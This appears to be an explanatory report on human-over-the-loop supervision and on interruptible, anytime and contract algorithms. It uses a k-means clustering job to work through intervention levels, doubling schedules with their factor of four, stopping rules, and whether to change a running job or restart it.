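# Human-over-the-loop supervision and interruptible algorithms

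## In the loop, over the loop and out of the loop

In human-over-the-loop supervision, an automated process runs without waiting for a person, who watches it and can step in. This is more commonly called "human on the loop". With a human in the loop, the process stops at set points until the person responds. With the human out of the loop, it runs to the end and nobody can override it. Pilots, power-plant operators and many people who run AI coding agents spend much of their working time over the loop.

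Human intervention is of little use if the process cannot be corrected. An interruptible algorithm is one whose data, model or settings a person can change mid-run using fewer resources than running it again. In *Formalizing Interruptible Algorithms for Human over-the-loop Analytics*, Graham, Liang and colleagues (2017) proposed combining such algorithms with human-over-the-loop supervision in data mining.

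### A ten-hour job

Suppose an analyst runs a ten-hour job to sort several million customer records into groups of similar customers. Four hours in, she checks a progress plot and sees that the job has merged two groups she knows are different.

The job uses k-means, an old and simple clustering method. Each record is a list of numbers (age, spending, visits per month), so it marks a point in space. The analyst picks k, the number of groups she wants, and the program does the following:

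1. Choose k of the points at random as starting centres.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving.

Every round compares n points with k centres, using θ numbers per comparison, so I rounds take about n × k × I × θ steps.

Six points on a line can show how a merge happens. The points 1, 2, 9, 10, 20 and 21 fall into three obvious pairs, but suppose k is set to 2, with starting centres at 1 and 20. The first centre is assigned 1, 2, 9 and 10 and moves to their average, 5.5. The second is assigned 20 and 21 and moves to 20.5. The centres then stop moving, and two pairs share a centre in the empty space between them. If the analyst adds a third centre at 10, the next round separates the pairs, and the centres settle at 1.5, 9.5 and 20.5. If she adds it at 21 instead, the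 method splits the pair that was already correct and leaves the other two merged. A correction can therefore be easy to make and still fail, and it helps if the person making it knows where the problem is.

The number k is a hyperparameter, a setting that a person chooses and the algorithm does not learn. A checkpoint is a saved state from which a process can resume or roll back. For k-means, it consists almost entirely of the current centres and the round number, provided that the data have not changed. The data may well change if the records form a data stream, in which new ones keep arriving while the analysis runs. Starting again is less attractive with a stream, because the first run's data are already out of date.

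With invented but plausible figures, the job needs a hundred rounds of six minutes each, and correcting the merge adds five rounds while the centres settle again.

With the analyst in the loop, the job stops after every round for her approval. If she answers in three minutes on average, each round takes nine minutes, and 105 rounds take 15.75 hours without breaks. If she starts the job at nine on Monday and works until five each day, it sits idle overnight and finishes shortly before five on Tuesday, nearly 32 hours after it began. Graham and colleagues also complain that interactive algorithms need somebody available for as long as they run.

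With the analyst over the loop, the job takes ten and a half hours. Her slowness adds little time because the job keeps running while she thinks, though some of that work rests on the wrong setting. With nobody watching, the job takes ten hours, she finds the merge when she reads the result, and a second run brings the total to twenty. In a halfway case that is common in practice, she sees the fault at hour four but the program accepts no changes, so she kills it and starts again, for a total of fourteen hours.

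When nothing goes wrong, the job that waits for approval still takes fifteen hours, while the others take ten. The extra five hours guarantee someone the chance to refuse at every round. Over-the-loop supervision doesn't guarantee this, and the whole saving depends on the analyst having looked at the plot.

### Which arrangement, and for what

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) is one of the few official documents to define all three arrangements, and it treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. It illustrates over-the-loop supervision with satellite navigation, where the driver can change the settings during a trip (because of congestion, for instance) without reprogramming the route. The PDPC advises organisations to choose an arrangement mainly by the probability and severity of harm,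 and also to consider whether the harm is reversible and whether a human could feasibly take part.

Sometimes feasibility alone determines whether a human can be in the loop. The ride-hailing company Grab makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If a person could approve one every second, Grab would need more than 80 people working without a break. A poor allocation also rarely endangers anyone. Grab leaves humans out of the loop and reviews the model's performance instead.

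A single system can also mix the arrangements. Suade Labs, which sells software for financial regulation, keeps a human in the loop to interpret its system's results, where mistakes are expensive, and over the loop to adjust whether the model errs towards false alarms or missed cases. AI coding agents, programs that write and run code over many steps, show a similar mix. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of specifications for such agents' working loops and found human approval in 36 percent of them, mostly where an action was destructive, financial, external or in production. Those seem sensible places to make an agent wait for approval. The paper also cites an experiment in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too readily, which is a reason not to require approval for every routine step.

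The idea behind "on the loop" is older than the name. Engineers called it supervisory control, and Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined it roughly as one or more people setting the starting conditions for a computer, monitoring it, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop by sensing and acting on the task without them. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still explains "on the loop" in those terms. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) adds that the supervisor steps in on their own judgement, without a request from the system.

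*Humanwashing* (2026) objects that describing a human as in, on or next to "the loop" reveals little about who controls what. It separates a control loop, through which a person can change what a machine does, from an information loop, which only keeps the person informed. The objection seems fair. An analyst who can watch the clustering job but can intervene only by killing it has the information but very little control, and in the figures above she loses three and a half hours as a result. Someone using the term loosely would still call her "on the loop".

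### The chain of an intervention

For a correction to work, the process has to show its state. The person has to notice the fault, understand it, decide what to do and act. Then the process has to incorporate the change and resume. Sheridan's list of a supervisor's tasks in *Automation* covers the human part: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Whether the process can show its state, incorporate the change and resume depends on how the software is built.

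Each link can break separately. A job that prints only "round 40 of 100" gives the analyst nothing to notice. A job that plots its centres is no better if she is in a meeting, and Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, in *From Interaction to Intervention*, concede that their whole approach faces the challenge of whether the user will recognise the need to intervene in time. (People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours, a problem with a long research literature of its own.)

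Understanding is a separate step because one symptom can have several causes. The two groups may have merged because k is too small, because the random starting centres were poorly placed, or because a faulty import blanked the column that distinguished them. Raising k would help with the first cause, might help with the second by luck, and would not fix the third. Even with the right diagnosis, the analyst has to judge whether the merge matters enough to act on, and she needs a control that works while the program is running. The program must not adopt the new k halfway through a round, when it has assigned only some of the points under the old setting, and it must continue from round 41 rather than restart from round 1.

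If each of these seven links held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold slightly less than half the time. The figures are made up and the links are surely not independent, but the multiplication explains why an excellent stop button or display may change little by itself.

### Intervention, emergency stop and reconfiguration

Schmidt and Herrmann, two German researchers in human-computer interaction, give the fullest account of what a supervisor might do. *Intervention User Interfaces* (2017) defines an intervention as an action by the user, while an automated system is in use, that "initiates a diversion from the predefined behavior". Interventions are unplanned and exceptional. They start quickly, take effect at once, and help to improve the automation over time.

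The pair measured control by its granularity, the number of actions a person needs to get the desired effect, and used parking to illustrate it. A driver parking by hand checks and corrects every 100 to 500 milliseconds, or 240 to 1,200 times in a two-minute manoeuvre. With parking assistance, she takes two actions, choosing a space and starting the procedure. A person who intervenes temporarily moves back towards finer-grained control.

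Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, turned this into a taxonomy of six levels. In the simplest case of his parking example, stop and resume, a driver sees small children approaching and halts the car until they have passed. If she sees that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, she can take the wheel and park the car herself, or she can tell the system to change direction further from the obstacle this time. The table lists his levels, and its last column applies them to the clustering job.

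| Level | What the person does | Herrmann's example | On the clustering job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process, which later resumes | Halts parking while children pass | Pauses until a late batch of records arrives |
| 2 | Takes over by hand for a while | Drives the car past a construction site | Moves misplaced records to the right group |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the time being | Makes the car turn earlier, away from the tree | Raises k by one for this run |
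| 4 | Changes a setting to find out what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed | Raises k on trial and goes back if the groups look worse |
| 5 | Changes a setting for a period ahead | Cuts the garden watering for some days | Schedules a higher k for the holiday season |
| 6 | Influences several connected processes | Delays several appliances until the sun is back | Changes k knowing that a pricing job reads the groups |

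The order is meant to reflect mental effort, which Herrmann equates with the amount of planning an intervention takes. He derived it from a psychological theory of action and did not test it. The order of the lower levels is especially open to doubt. Moving thousands of records by hand (level 2) is far more work than typing a new k (level 3), even if it takes less foresight, so the levels don't reliably show a designer which interventions will tire a supervisor most.

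Herrmann insists that none of this is an emergency stop. An emergency stop ends the process, and restarting may be slow and awkward, so people avoid the button and let a faulty process run, or find some way around it. The clustering job creates the same incentive. Killing it at hour nine throws away nine hours of work, compared with four at hour four, so the later the analyst notices a moderate fault, the more tempting it is to live with it.

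The automatic emergency brake in trucks shows what can go wrong when the driver can only switch a system on or off. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the system may brake although the driver sees no need. Some drivers switch it off in annoyance and forget to switch it back on, which Schmidt and Herrmann say regularly causes accidents. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the brake for a limited time, after which the brake comes back on by itself and signals that it has done so. Herrmann and colleagues would make permanent deactivation impossible and suggest that starting a suspension might require two people but ending it only one.

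Unlike an intervention, a reconfiguration is permanent. Herrmann gives the example of an office coffee machine with a knob for extra water. If the knob silently changes the default instead of adjusting one cup, the next person won't get the coffee they expect. An analyst who needs one more group today faces the same problem if she shares her configuration file with six colleagues. But when people keep making the same correction, that is evidence that the default is wrong. If nearly everyone adds water, somebody should change the preset amount, so Herrmann wants systems to record interventions and the reasons for them.

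He uses the word intervenability for a system whose interface combines all this, so that people can observe the process selectively, see what they could change, and easily start, end or undo a change. He says no complete interface of this kind exists yet, only scattered instances such as the party mode on a heating system. He also thinks laboratory experiments would be difficult, since people intervene in response to problems that nobody can anticipate or reproduce on demand. The account is therefore a design argument with good examples, and nobody has yet shown that people supervise better with such an interface than without one.

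It also fits some processes better than others. A new k for a ten-hour job is automatically temporary because it expires when the job ends. A clustering process on a data stream has no last round, so a changed k stays until someone changes it back. This is the truck driver's problem again, and the designer has to decide whether and when the change should expire.

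## Algorithms that can be stopped at any moment

An anytime algorithm returns an answer whenever someone stops it, and the answer usually gets better the longer the algorithm runs. K-means clustering can work this way because it has a complete set of centres after every round. If the program saves those centres, an analyst can stop the job at any moment and still have a rough but usable grouping, instead of losing nine hours of work by stopping it at hour nine.

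Many papers call such algorithms "interruptible", meaning only that a user can stop them without notice and still get an answer. Graham and colleagues use the word for an algorithm that a person can change mid-run with little extra work, and the rest of this report does the same. An algorithm can have either property without the other. A program that adds up a year's invoices can remove a duplicate halfway through by subtracting it, but it can't give the annual total until it has read the last invoice. A k-means program may be able to return its current centres at any moment but have no way to accept a new k during the run.

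### The robot at the conveyor belt

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, coined the term "anytime algorithm" while working on a problem in robotics. A robot stands at a conveyor belt, and a partition hides part of the belt from its camera. Someone behind the partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals. Once an object appears, the robot has to classify it before it reaches the end of the belt and, in the simplest version, press a button that sends it to the right bin. The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. But the time available varies, because the belt may speed up or several objects may arrive together.

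A program that always needs four seconds does badly here, because the robot has no answer if the object leaves after three seconds, and six seconds go unused if it stays for ten. Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that a system could suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that would give some answer whenever they were stopped, and whose answers would improve with time in a well-behaved way. They thought the last two properties distinguished anytime algorithms from traditional ones.

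Being able to suspend an analysis with little overhead matters when one processor has to analyse several objects on the belt. Dean and Boddy's method gives each small slice of processor time to the object that will benefit most. If one more second would raise the chance of correct classification by two percentage points for one object and thirty for another, the method gives that time to the latter. It plans backwards from the last deadline, because the final seconds can only go to the last object, while the early ones can go to any of them.

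### Performance profiles

This kind of planning requires an estimate of how much the answer would improve with more time. A performance profile provides this by giving the quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. Dean and Boddy sketched several possible shapes. A one-shot algorithm, such as the invoice program, has no useful answer until it finishes, and the answer doesn't improve after that. Other profiles rise in a straight line, sometimes up to a ceiling. In a profile with diminishing returns, each extra second adds no more quality than the one before. K-means often has roughly this profile, because the centres tend to move far in the first rounds and very little in later ones.

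The same algorithm does better on some data than on others, so a profile useful for planning gives the expected quality, averaged over many runs. Suppose the analyst scores her groupings from 0 to 100 by how closely the records sit around their centres. In her past jobs (invented for this example), half the runs improved quickly and half slowly.

| Hours of running | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
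| Score of a fast run | 60 | 80 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| Score of a slow run | 20 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 84 | 90 |
| Average (the performance profile) | 40 | 60 | 74 | 83 | 88 | 91 |

The average hides a good deal. After three hours the expected score is 74, but no individual run scores 74 at that point.

Planning gets harder when one anytime algorithm feeds another. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys this problem. If one program cleans customer records and a second clusters them, an extra hour of cleaning leaves an hour less for clustering but gives it better data to work on. Whoever divides the time needs to know how the quality of the second program's answer depends on both its running time and the quality of its input.

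### Contract algorithms and the factor of four

Some algorithms, called contract algorithms, can trade time for quality only if they have their time budget at the start. A route planner, for example, might lay a coarse grid over the map if it has one minute and a fine grid if it has ten. If someone stops the ten-minute run at minute nine, there may be no route at all. If the deadline moves to minute fifteen, the planner may be unable to make good use of the extra five minutes.

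Contract algorithms are less convenient than algorithms that a user can stop without notice, but Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues point out in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (2002) that contract algorithms are often more intuitive to design and easier to build and maintain. In 1991, Russell and Zilberstein proposed a simple way to make a contract algorithm interruptible. The system runs the algorithm with a budget of 1 unit of time, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. When interrupted, it returns the result of the longest run that has finished.

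The conversion wastes time, and the worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends. Suppose it comes just before the run with budget 2ʲ is complete. The time used so far is almost

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ʲ = 2ʲ⁺¹ − 1,

and the best finished run had a budget of 2ʲ⁻¹. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 4 − 1/2ʲ⁻¹, which is always less than four and gets closer to four as the runs get longer. An interruption just before hour 15, for instance, catches the eight-hour run unfinished and returns the result of the four-hour run, a factor of 3.75. About half the time has gone into the unfinished run and about a quarter into shorter runs that the four-hour result has superseded. Had the interruption come just after hour 15, the eight-hour result would have been ready and the factor would have been a little under two.

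The worst-case factor is called the acceleration ratio because it is also the speed-up that would cancel the loss. On a machine four times as fast, the doubling schedule always does at least as well as a single run on the original machine with the interruption time known in advance.

Doubling is the best fixed multiple for lengthening the runs. If each run is a times as long as the one before, the same calculation gives a worst-case factor of a²/(a − 1), which is 4.5 for a = 1.5, 4 for a = 2 and 4.5 again for a = 3. The factor rises below 2 because too much time goes to runs that are soon superseded, and above 2 because too much work is unfinished when the interruption comes. This doesn't rule out a better irregular sequence.

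Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, did rule it out for a single processor. Bernstein and colleagues later gave a proof for any number of processors, and with one processor it is short enough to follow here. Each run can be taken to be longer than the last, since a run that is no longer than an earlier one adds nothing. Let Sⱼ be the total time elapsed when run j ends, and let R be the factor that the schedule guarantees. Just before run j + 1 ends, the elapsed time is almost Sⱼ₊₁, and the best result comes from run j, which took Sⱼ − Sⱼ₋₁. The guarantee therefore requires

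Sⱼ₊₁ ≤ R × (Sⱼ − Sⱼ₋₁).

Write gⱼ for Sⱼ₊₁/Sⱼ, the factor by which the total grows from one run to the next. Dividing both sides by Sⱼ gives

gⱼ ≤ R × (1 − 1/gⱼ₋₁).

If the growth factor ever stays the same or rises from one run to the next, the inequality still holds with the newer value g in both places, and rearranging it gives R ≥ g²/(g − 1). If the growth factor falls at every step, it approaches a limit, because it can't drop below 1, and that limit satisfies the same inequality. g²/(g − 1) is never less than 4, because that would require g² − 4g + 4, which equals (g − 2)², to be negative. So no schedule on one processor can guarantee an R below 4.

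Adding processors lowers this factor. Bernstein and colleagues assign the runs to m processors in turn, making each run (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the previous one, and prove that the best possible factor is (m + 1)^((m + 1)/m)/m. This is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.9 for four, and it approaches one as the number of processors grows. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* solves the more general case in which several problems share the processors.

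The factor of four measures lost time, and the resulting loss of quality depends on the performance profile. If a contract algorithm had the average profile in the table, an interruption at hour 4 could in the worst case return a one-hour result, which scores 40 instead of 83. An interruption at hour 20 would return at least a five-hour result, which scores 88, and by then the curve is nearly flat. The calculation assumes that every run starts from scratch. Bernstein and colleagues note that some algorithms can save information from one run to speed up the next, so the true loss may be smaller for them.

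### When the interruption is predictable

An interruption just before a long run ends is bad luck, and people often have some idea of when they will need an answer. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, give the example of a medical diagnosis system that an expert will probably consult before a scheduled operation. They look for schedules that benefit from a correct prediction of the interruption time but still guarantee some level of performance if the prediction is wrong.

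Angelopoulos and Kamali keep the doubling but scale the schedule so that one run ends exactly at the predicted time. If the prediction is ten hours, the last run before the operation takes five hours, the one before it two and a half, and so on, with the earlier runs together filling the first five hours. If the prediction is right, the system has a five-hour result after ten hours, a factor of two. The factor is never worse than four even if the prediction is wrong, because the runs still double. They proved that no schedule with a guarantee of four can do better than two on a correct prediction. A schedule with a weaker guarantee can. Tripling the runs, for example, gives 1.5 when the prediction is right and 4.5 at worst.

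If the doctor arrives a minute early, the five-hour run is unfinished, the best available result comes from a run of two and a half hours, and the factor is back at almost four. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, proved that every schedule with the ideal combination of four and two has this weakness, however small the prediction error. Angelopoulos and Kamali's remedy is a buffer. If the schedule aims for hour nine instead of hour ten, the last run takes four and a half hours. A correct prediction now gives a factor of 2.2 instead of 2, but the doctor can come up to an hour early and still get the result of that run. The buffer seems well worth the slightly worse factor for any prediction that comes from a human diary.

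The 2024 paper also considers vaguer predictions. If the prediction is a probability distribution over interruption times, there is always a schedule that keeps the guarantee of four and achieves a factor of about 2.77 (4 × ln 2) or better on average over the distribution. If the prediction is a list of possible times, the best factor a schedule can guarantee for all of them is about 2.8 with two times and 3.2 with three, approaching four as the list grows.

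Infinitely many schedules guarantee a factor of four, but they perform differently when the prediction is somewhat wrong. In *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025) let the designer specify how much errors of each size matter, then choose the schedule that stays closest to the performance possible with perfect foresight under the same guarantee. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) covers predictions that change during the run. If the hospital postpones the operation from hour ten to hour fourteen, an algorithm can recompute the remaining runs for the new time while keeping the worst-case guarantee.

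This work is useful for over-the-loop supervision because a supervisor's habits can help predict when she will check on a program. If an analyst always checks her jobs before lunch, a program that produces its results in batches can aim to finish one a little before noon.

### When to stop

An anytime algorithm can stop without a person's intervention if it is programmed to continue only while the expected gain in quality is greater than the harm from the delay. Suppose the analyst's colleagues are waiting for the groups, and she judges each hour of waiting to be as bad as losing ten points of quality. According to the average profile, the first hour adds 40 points, the second 20, the third 14 and the fourth 9. The job should therefore stop after three hours, with a score of 74 and a net value of 74 − 30 = 44. Stopping an hour earlier would give a net value of 40, and an hour later 43.

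Looking only one hour ahead works here because the returns diminish, but it fails for a one-shot algorithm. Suppose a job takes four hours and is worth 100 points when it finishes, or 60 after deducting 40 for the time it takes. The first hour adds nothing, so the rule would stop the job before it began. A safer version compares stopping now with every later stopping time.

Three hours is also the wrong stopping time for both kinds of run in the table. A fast run should stop after two hours, when its net value is 60 instead of 58, and a slow run should stop after four, when its net value is 35 instead of 30. Checking the score once, after the first hour, is enough to tell them apart. Stopping each kind at its best time yields 47.5 on average, compared with 44 for the fixed time, so the check is worthwhile if it reduces the net value by less than 3.5 points.

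Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) developed a technique for this kind of run-time monitoring. It accounts for how much the algorithm's performance varies, how the value of an answer changes with time, how well the monitor can estimate the quality of the current answer, and the overhead of monitoring. If all runs improved at the same rate, monitoring would provide no useful information, and stopping at a fixed time would work just as well.

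Their later paper, *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, uses dynamic programming, a method that solves a series of decisions by starting with the last one. At the latest hour worth considering, the only choice is to stop. An hour earlier, the value of continuing is already known, so one can compare it with the value of stopping for each possible score. Working back to the start produces a policy for the whole run, including when to check the score. In the example, if each check deducts two points, the policy is to check only once, after an hour. Because the method accounts for the whole remaining run, it would also let the four-hour one-shot job finish.

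### What stopping cannot correct

All these rules depend on a score that the program can calculate, and a run with the wrong setting can score steadily better while it settles on the wrong answer. The six points on a line from the earlier example (1, 2, 9, 10, 20 and 21) illustrate this. K-means error is commonly measured as the sum of the squared distances from each point to its centre, which the algorithm never increases between rounds. With k set to 2 and centres starting at 1 and 20, the sum is 147. It falls to 65.5 after one round and stays there however long the program runs.

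Because the curve flattens after a large improvement, a monitor following its rule correctly would stop the algorithm while two of the three pairs are still merged. Adding the third centre at 10 lowers the sum to 1.5 in a single round, which running longer with two centres could not have done.

The program also can't just choose the k that gives the lowest error. With six centres, one on each point, the error would be zero and the grouping would be useless. Somebody has to know that these customers come in three kinds, or at least recognise that two of the kinds don't belong together.

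The anytime property helps that person because she can always inspect the current answer. But if she can then only stop the job, she still has to start a second run.

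## Algorithms that can be changed while they run: definition and cost

Graham and colleagues wanted to spare the analyst a second run. They argue that an anytime algorithm only refines its answer under the settings she started with, and that an interactive algorithm stops to wait for her input. An interruptible algorithm accepts corrections while it runs and continues as normal if she makes none.

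The formal definition applies to one attribute of an algorithm at a time, which can be its data, its model or a hyperparameter. In k-means, an analyst might remove a faulty customer record (data), move a centre (model) or raise k (hyperparameter). O(A) describes how the number of steps needed to run algorithm A grows with the size of its inputs, and O(C) describes the same for making change C. If C is a change to attribute U and O(A) > O(C), then A is interruptible in U.

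An algorithm can be interruptible in one attribute but not another. The invoice program can drop a duplicate with little computation, but it has to read all the invoices again if the analyst changes the rule for which ones count.

To compare changes, Graham and colleagues divide one cost by the other:

interruptibility index = O(A) / O(C).

When the index is above one, the change takes fewer resources than a run, and a higher index means a more interruptible algorithm. When the index is one or below, they recommend running the algorithm again.

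### The index for a million customers

A k-means job with 1,000,000 records, 20 clusters, 100 rounds and 50 numbers per record takes about 1,000,000 × 20 × 100 × 50 = 10¹¹ steps.

If the analyst corrects one record, the program doesn't have to add up the whole cluster again, because the cluster's centre is an average. In a cluster of 50,000 records, each of the centre's 50 numbers changes by 1/50,000 of the correction to the matching number in the record. Graham and colleagues count this as θ steps, where θ is how many numbers each record has, in this case 50. The index is 10¹¹/50, or two billion.

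In their procedure for raising k, the program creates a new cluster and moves one randomly chosen record into it, which again takes about 50 steps and gives an index of two billion.

### The cost of settling again

The figure of two billion covers only the cost of applying the change. Afterwards the centres have to settle again. Suppose the analyst raises k after round 60 and the job then needs 30 more rounds. They take about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps, compared with 10¹¹ for a fresh run of 100 rounds, so the interruption is about 3.3 times cheaper than starting again. (The extra centre makes every round 5 percent slower in both cases, which leaves the ratio unchanged.)

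Even the first of those rounds takes far more steps than the change itself. Bhattacharya, Costa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully Dynamic Euclidean k-Means* that inserting or deleting a single centre can force a program to reassign a number of points proportional to the size of the data set. Here, comparing every record with the new centre alone takes 50 million steps, a million times the 50 steps in the index.

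How many rounds a changed job needs depends on the data and on how fully it has to settle. Random swap clustering repeatedly moves one centre to a random record, runs a few rounds of k-means and keeps the move if the error falls. *Efficiency of random swap clustering* reports experiments in which two rounds per move worked slightly better than other numbers, though the exact choice mattered little. If two rounds were enough for the analyst's change, it would need 50 times less computation than a fresh run. That is a very good result, but the reduction is still 40 million times smaller than the index's.

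Counting these rounds as part of the change causes a problem for the definition, because O(A) and O(C) ignore constant factors. If settling again always takes 30 percent as many rounds as a full run, the work for each grows at the same rate and the index is one. By the paper's rule, k-means would then not be interruptible in k and the analyst should start again, even though changing the job saves her 70 percent of the work.

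### Growth rates and costs

Ignoring constant factors can also make a change seem to take far fewer steps than it does. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps to process n records, and changing it takes 1,000 × n steps. The index leaves out the 1,000 and equals n, so with 500 records the change appears to take 1/500 as many steps as a run. In fact, the run takes 250,000 steps and the change takes 500,000. Graham and colleagues suggest that analysts calculate a numerical value of the index to compare interruptions, but the value means little unless someone has measured the constants.

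They also draw conclusions that the index doesn't support. They rank correcting a record as less demanding than raising k, although both changes have the same index. Their reasons are that k appears in the formula and that raising it slows the algorithm down. But k appears in the formula for both changes, and the slowdown of 5 percent per round mentioned above affects the rest of the run, which the index leaves out.

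Elsewhere they compare an interruption whose index grows with the square of a hyperparameter with one whose index grows in proportion to it, and say the first takes more steps. Their own definition implies the opposite. Suppose the hyperparameter is 100 and the run takes 100² = 10,000 steps. A change that takes one step has an index of 10,000, the square of the hyperparameter, while a change that takes 100 steps has an index of 100, the hyperparameter itself. They seem to have mistaken growth in the number of steps the algorithm takes, which is the numerator, for growth in the number the change takes.

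### Change it or start again?

An analyst deciding what to do at hour four needs a simpler comparison. She should change the running job if

cost of the change + cost of the rest of the run < cost of a restart.

Under this rule, the work already done matters only if it shortens the rest of the run. In the ten-hour job from the beginning of this report, correcting the merge after round 40 leaves 65 rounds, or six and a half hours, compared with ten hours for a restart. Correcting it after round 90 leaves only an hour and a half. Changing the job therefore saves the most time when she discovers the error late, which is also when killing it would waste the most work.

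This assumes that the early rounds are still useful. If a faulty import blanked a column that distinguishes many of the groups, the centres may be so far off that the corrected job needs nearly as many rounds as a restart.

A comparison between changing a running job and restarting it should include people's time and any waiting. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) notes that a restarted job may have to queue again on a shared computing cluster. But the comparison should use the least demanding restart available. If the analyst's program saves its centres and lets her supply starting centres, she can stop the job and start a new one from the old centres plus one more. That takes hardly more work than changing the running job. For k-means, then, much of the benefit comes from keeping the centres, and a job that accepts changes mid-run mainly spares her the loading and queueing.

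Changes can also fail. If p is the probability that the changed run turns out to be useless and she has to restart after all, the expected cost of trying is the change, plus the rest of the run, plus p times a restart. Rearranged, the rule becomes

cost of the change + cost of the rest of the run < (1 − p) × cost of a restart.

With 30 rounds left against 100, she should try the change unless she thinks it more than 70 percent likely to fail.

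Graham and colleagues put the new centre on a random record for simplicity, but that would usually fail this test. Suppose the customers form 21 groups of equal size and the job has 20 centres, one of which covers two groups. A random record has a 2 in 21 chance of belonging to one of those two groups, so the change fails about 90 percent of the time. An analyst who can point to the merged groups avoids nearly all of that risk. A program could instead test each random placement for two rounds and keep the one that lowers the error most clearly, but it would need 10.5 attempts on average, or 21 rounds. At six minutes a round, the analyst saves about two hours by knowing where the fault lies.

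The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes trying several values of k as the typical way to choose one. Restarting for each of five values would take five runs of 100 rounds, or 500 rounds in total. If the analyst instead ran the job once and then raised k four times, at 30 rounds each, she would need 220 rounds. Graham and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce this kind of trial and error, and it is probably the best case for their idea.

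### A changed run can give a different answer

The rule compares costs and assumes that both runs would give equally good answers. The runs may give different answers, because the result of k-means depends on where the centres start. A changed run starts from its existing centres, while a fresh run starts from new ones.

The six points used earlier (1, 2, 9, 10, 20 and 21) are few enough to check every case. The interrupted job has centres at 5.5 and 20.5. Adding a third centre on a randomly chosen point leads to the three correct pairs in four cases out of six, and fails only on 20 and 21. A fresh run with k set to 3 can start from any three of the six points, and 14 of the 20 possible starts lead to the correct pairs. One start that fails is 1, 2 and 9, where the centres settle at 1, 2 and 15 and the upper four points stay together.

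So the restart succeeds 70 percent of the time and the random change 67 percent. If the analyst places the new centre anywhere in the merged group, the change always succeeds. In this tiny example, a fresh run is therefore not necessarily more reliable than changing the current one.

A bad start can do much more harm on large data sets. *Local Search k-means++ with Foresight* (2024) notes that the result can be arbitrarily bad in constructed worst cases. In *How much can k-means be improved by using better initialization and repeats?*, Fränti and Sieranoja found that a better way to choose the starting centres cut the share of wrong clusters in their benchmark from 15 to 6 percent on average, and that repeating the algorithm 100 times cut it to 1 percent. Those gains came where clusters overlap. They found that the result depends completely on the start when clusters are well separated. An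 analyst who keeps changing one run never gets the benefit of fresh starts, though 100 fresh starts would require 100 runs.

*A Geometric Approach to k-means* (2022) deals with results where a bad start has left one centre covering several true groups and two others sharing a single group. Raising k could separate the merged groups but would leave the other group split in two. The paper's method instead splits the first centre, merges the other two, and reruns k-means with the same k.

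The same question matters more for neural networks, since retraining from scratch may take months. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) describes experiments in which networks were trained on half of a standard collection of small photographs, then on the whole collection. These networks did worse on new images than networks trained on the whole collection from the start. Some hyperparameter settings closed the gap, but only by eliminating the advantage of the earlier training.

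Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide a much larger comparison. OpenAI Five, their system for playing the video game Dota 2, trained over ten months while the game, the program and the network kept changing. They made more than twenty major changes by converting the old network into one that fitted the new conditions and played equally well, a procedure they called surgery. They did this to a saved network between stretches of training, not during them, but they faced the same choice between changing and restarting.

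Afterwards they trained a new network from scratch under the final conditions, which took two months and about 20 percent of the computation that OpenAI Five had used. Twenty such restarts would have taken 40 months instead of ten, although Berner and colleagues say they would probably have made fewer changes in that case. Since a change was due every week or two and a restart took two months, surgery was clearly the better choice under the break-even rule.

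But the fresh network won over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, whose skill had levelled off at a lower point. We can't tell how much of the difference surgery caused, because this was only one pair of runs and the fresh one also had ten months of lessons built into its settings. The result does suggest that it is sensible to change the run while the conditions are still changing, and to restart once after they have stopped.

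The result can also depend on who intervenes. Zhang and colleagues built a system for adjusting neural networks during training. In one case study, an expert watched a small language model train and adjusted its learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. The expert's run ended with a lower error than a run on a fixed schedule. Zhang and colleagues warn that another expert might have made different adjustments and got a different result, so their system logs every intervention for replay. They didn't compare the expert's run with a restart on a better schedule, so the study doesn't show whether intervening used fewer resources than restarting would have.

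### Algorithms with a guaranteed update cost

Computer scientists have long studied algorithms that update an answer when the input changes. They call these algorithms incremental or, if the input can both grow and shrink, dynamic. They measure an update by all the computation needed to get a valid answer again, which the interruptibility index does not include.

*On the computational complexity of dynamic graphs problems* observes that an incremental algorithm may in the worst case take as long as a fresh run, so comparing the two doesn't help anyone choose between incremental algorithms. It proposes measuring update time against the combined size of the change in the input and the resulting change in the output. An algorithm is "bounded" if its update time depends only on that size. A bounded version of k-means would take the same time to process a correction affecting two groups whether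 there were 20 groups or 2,000.

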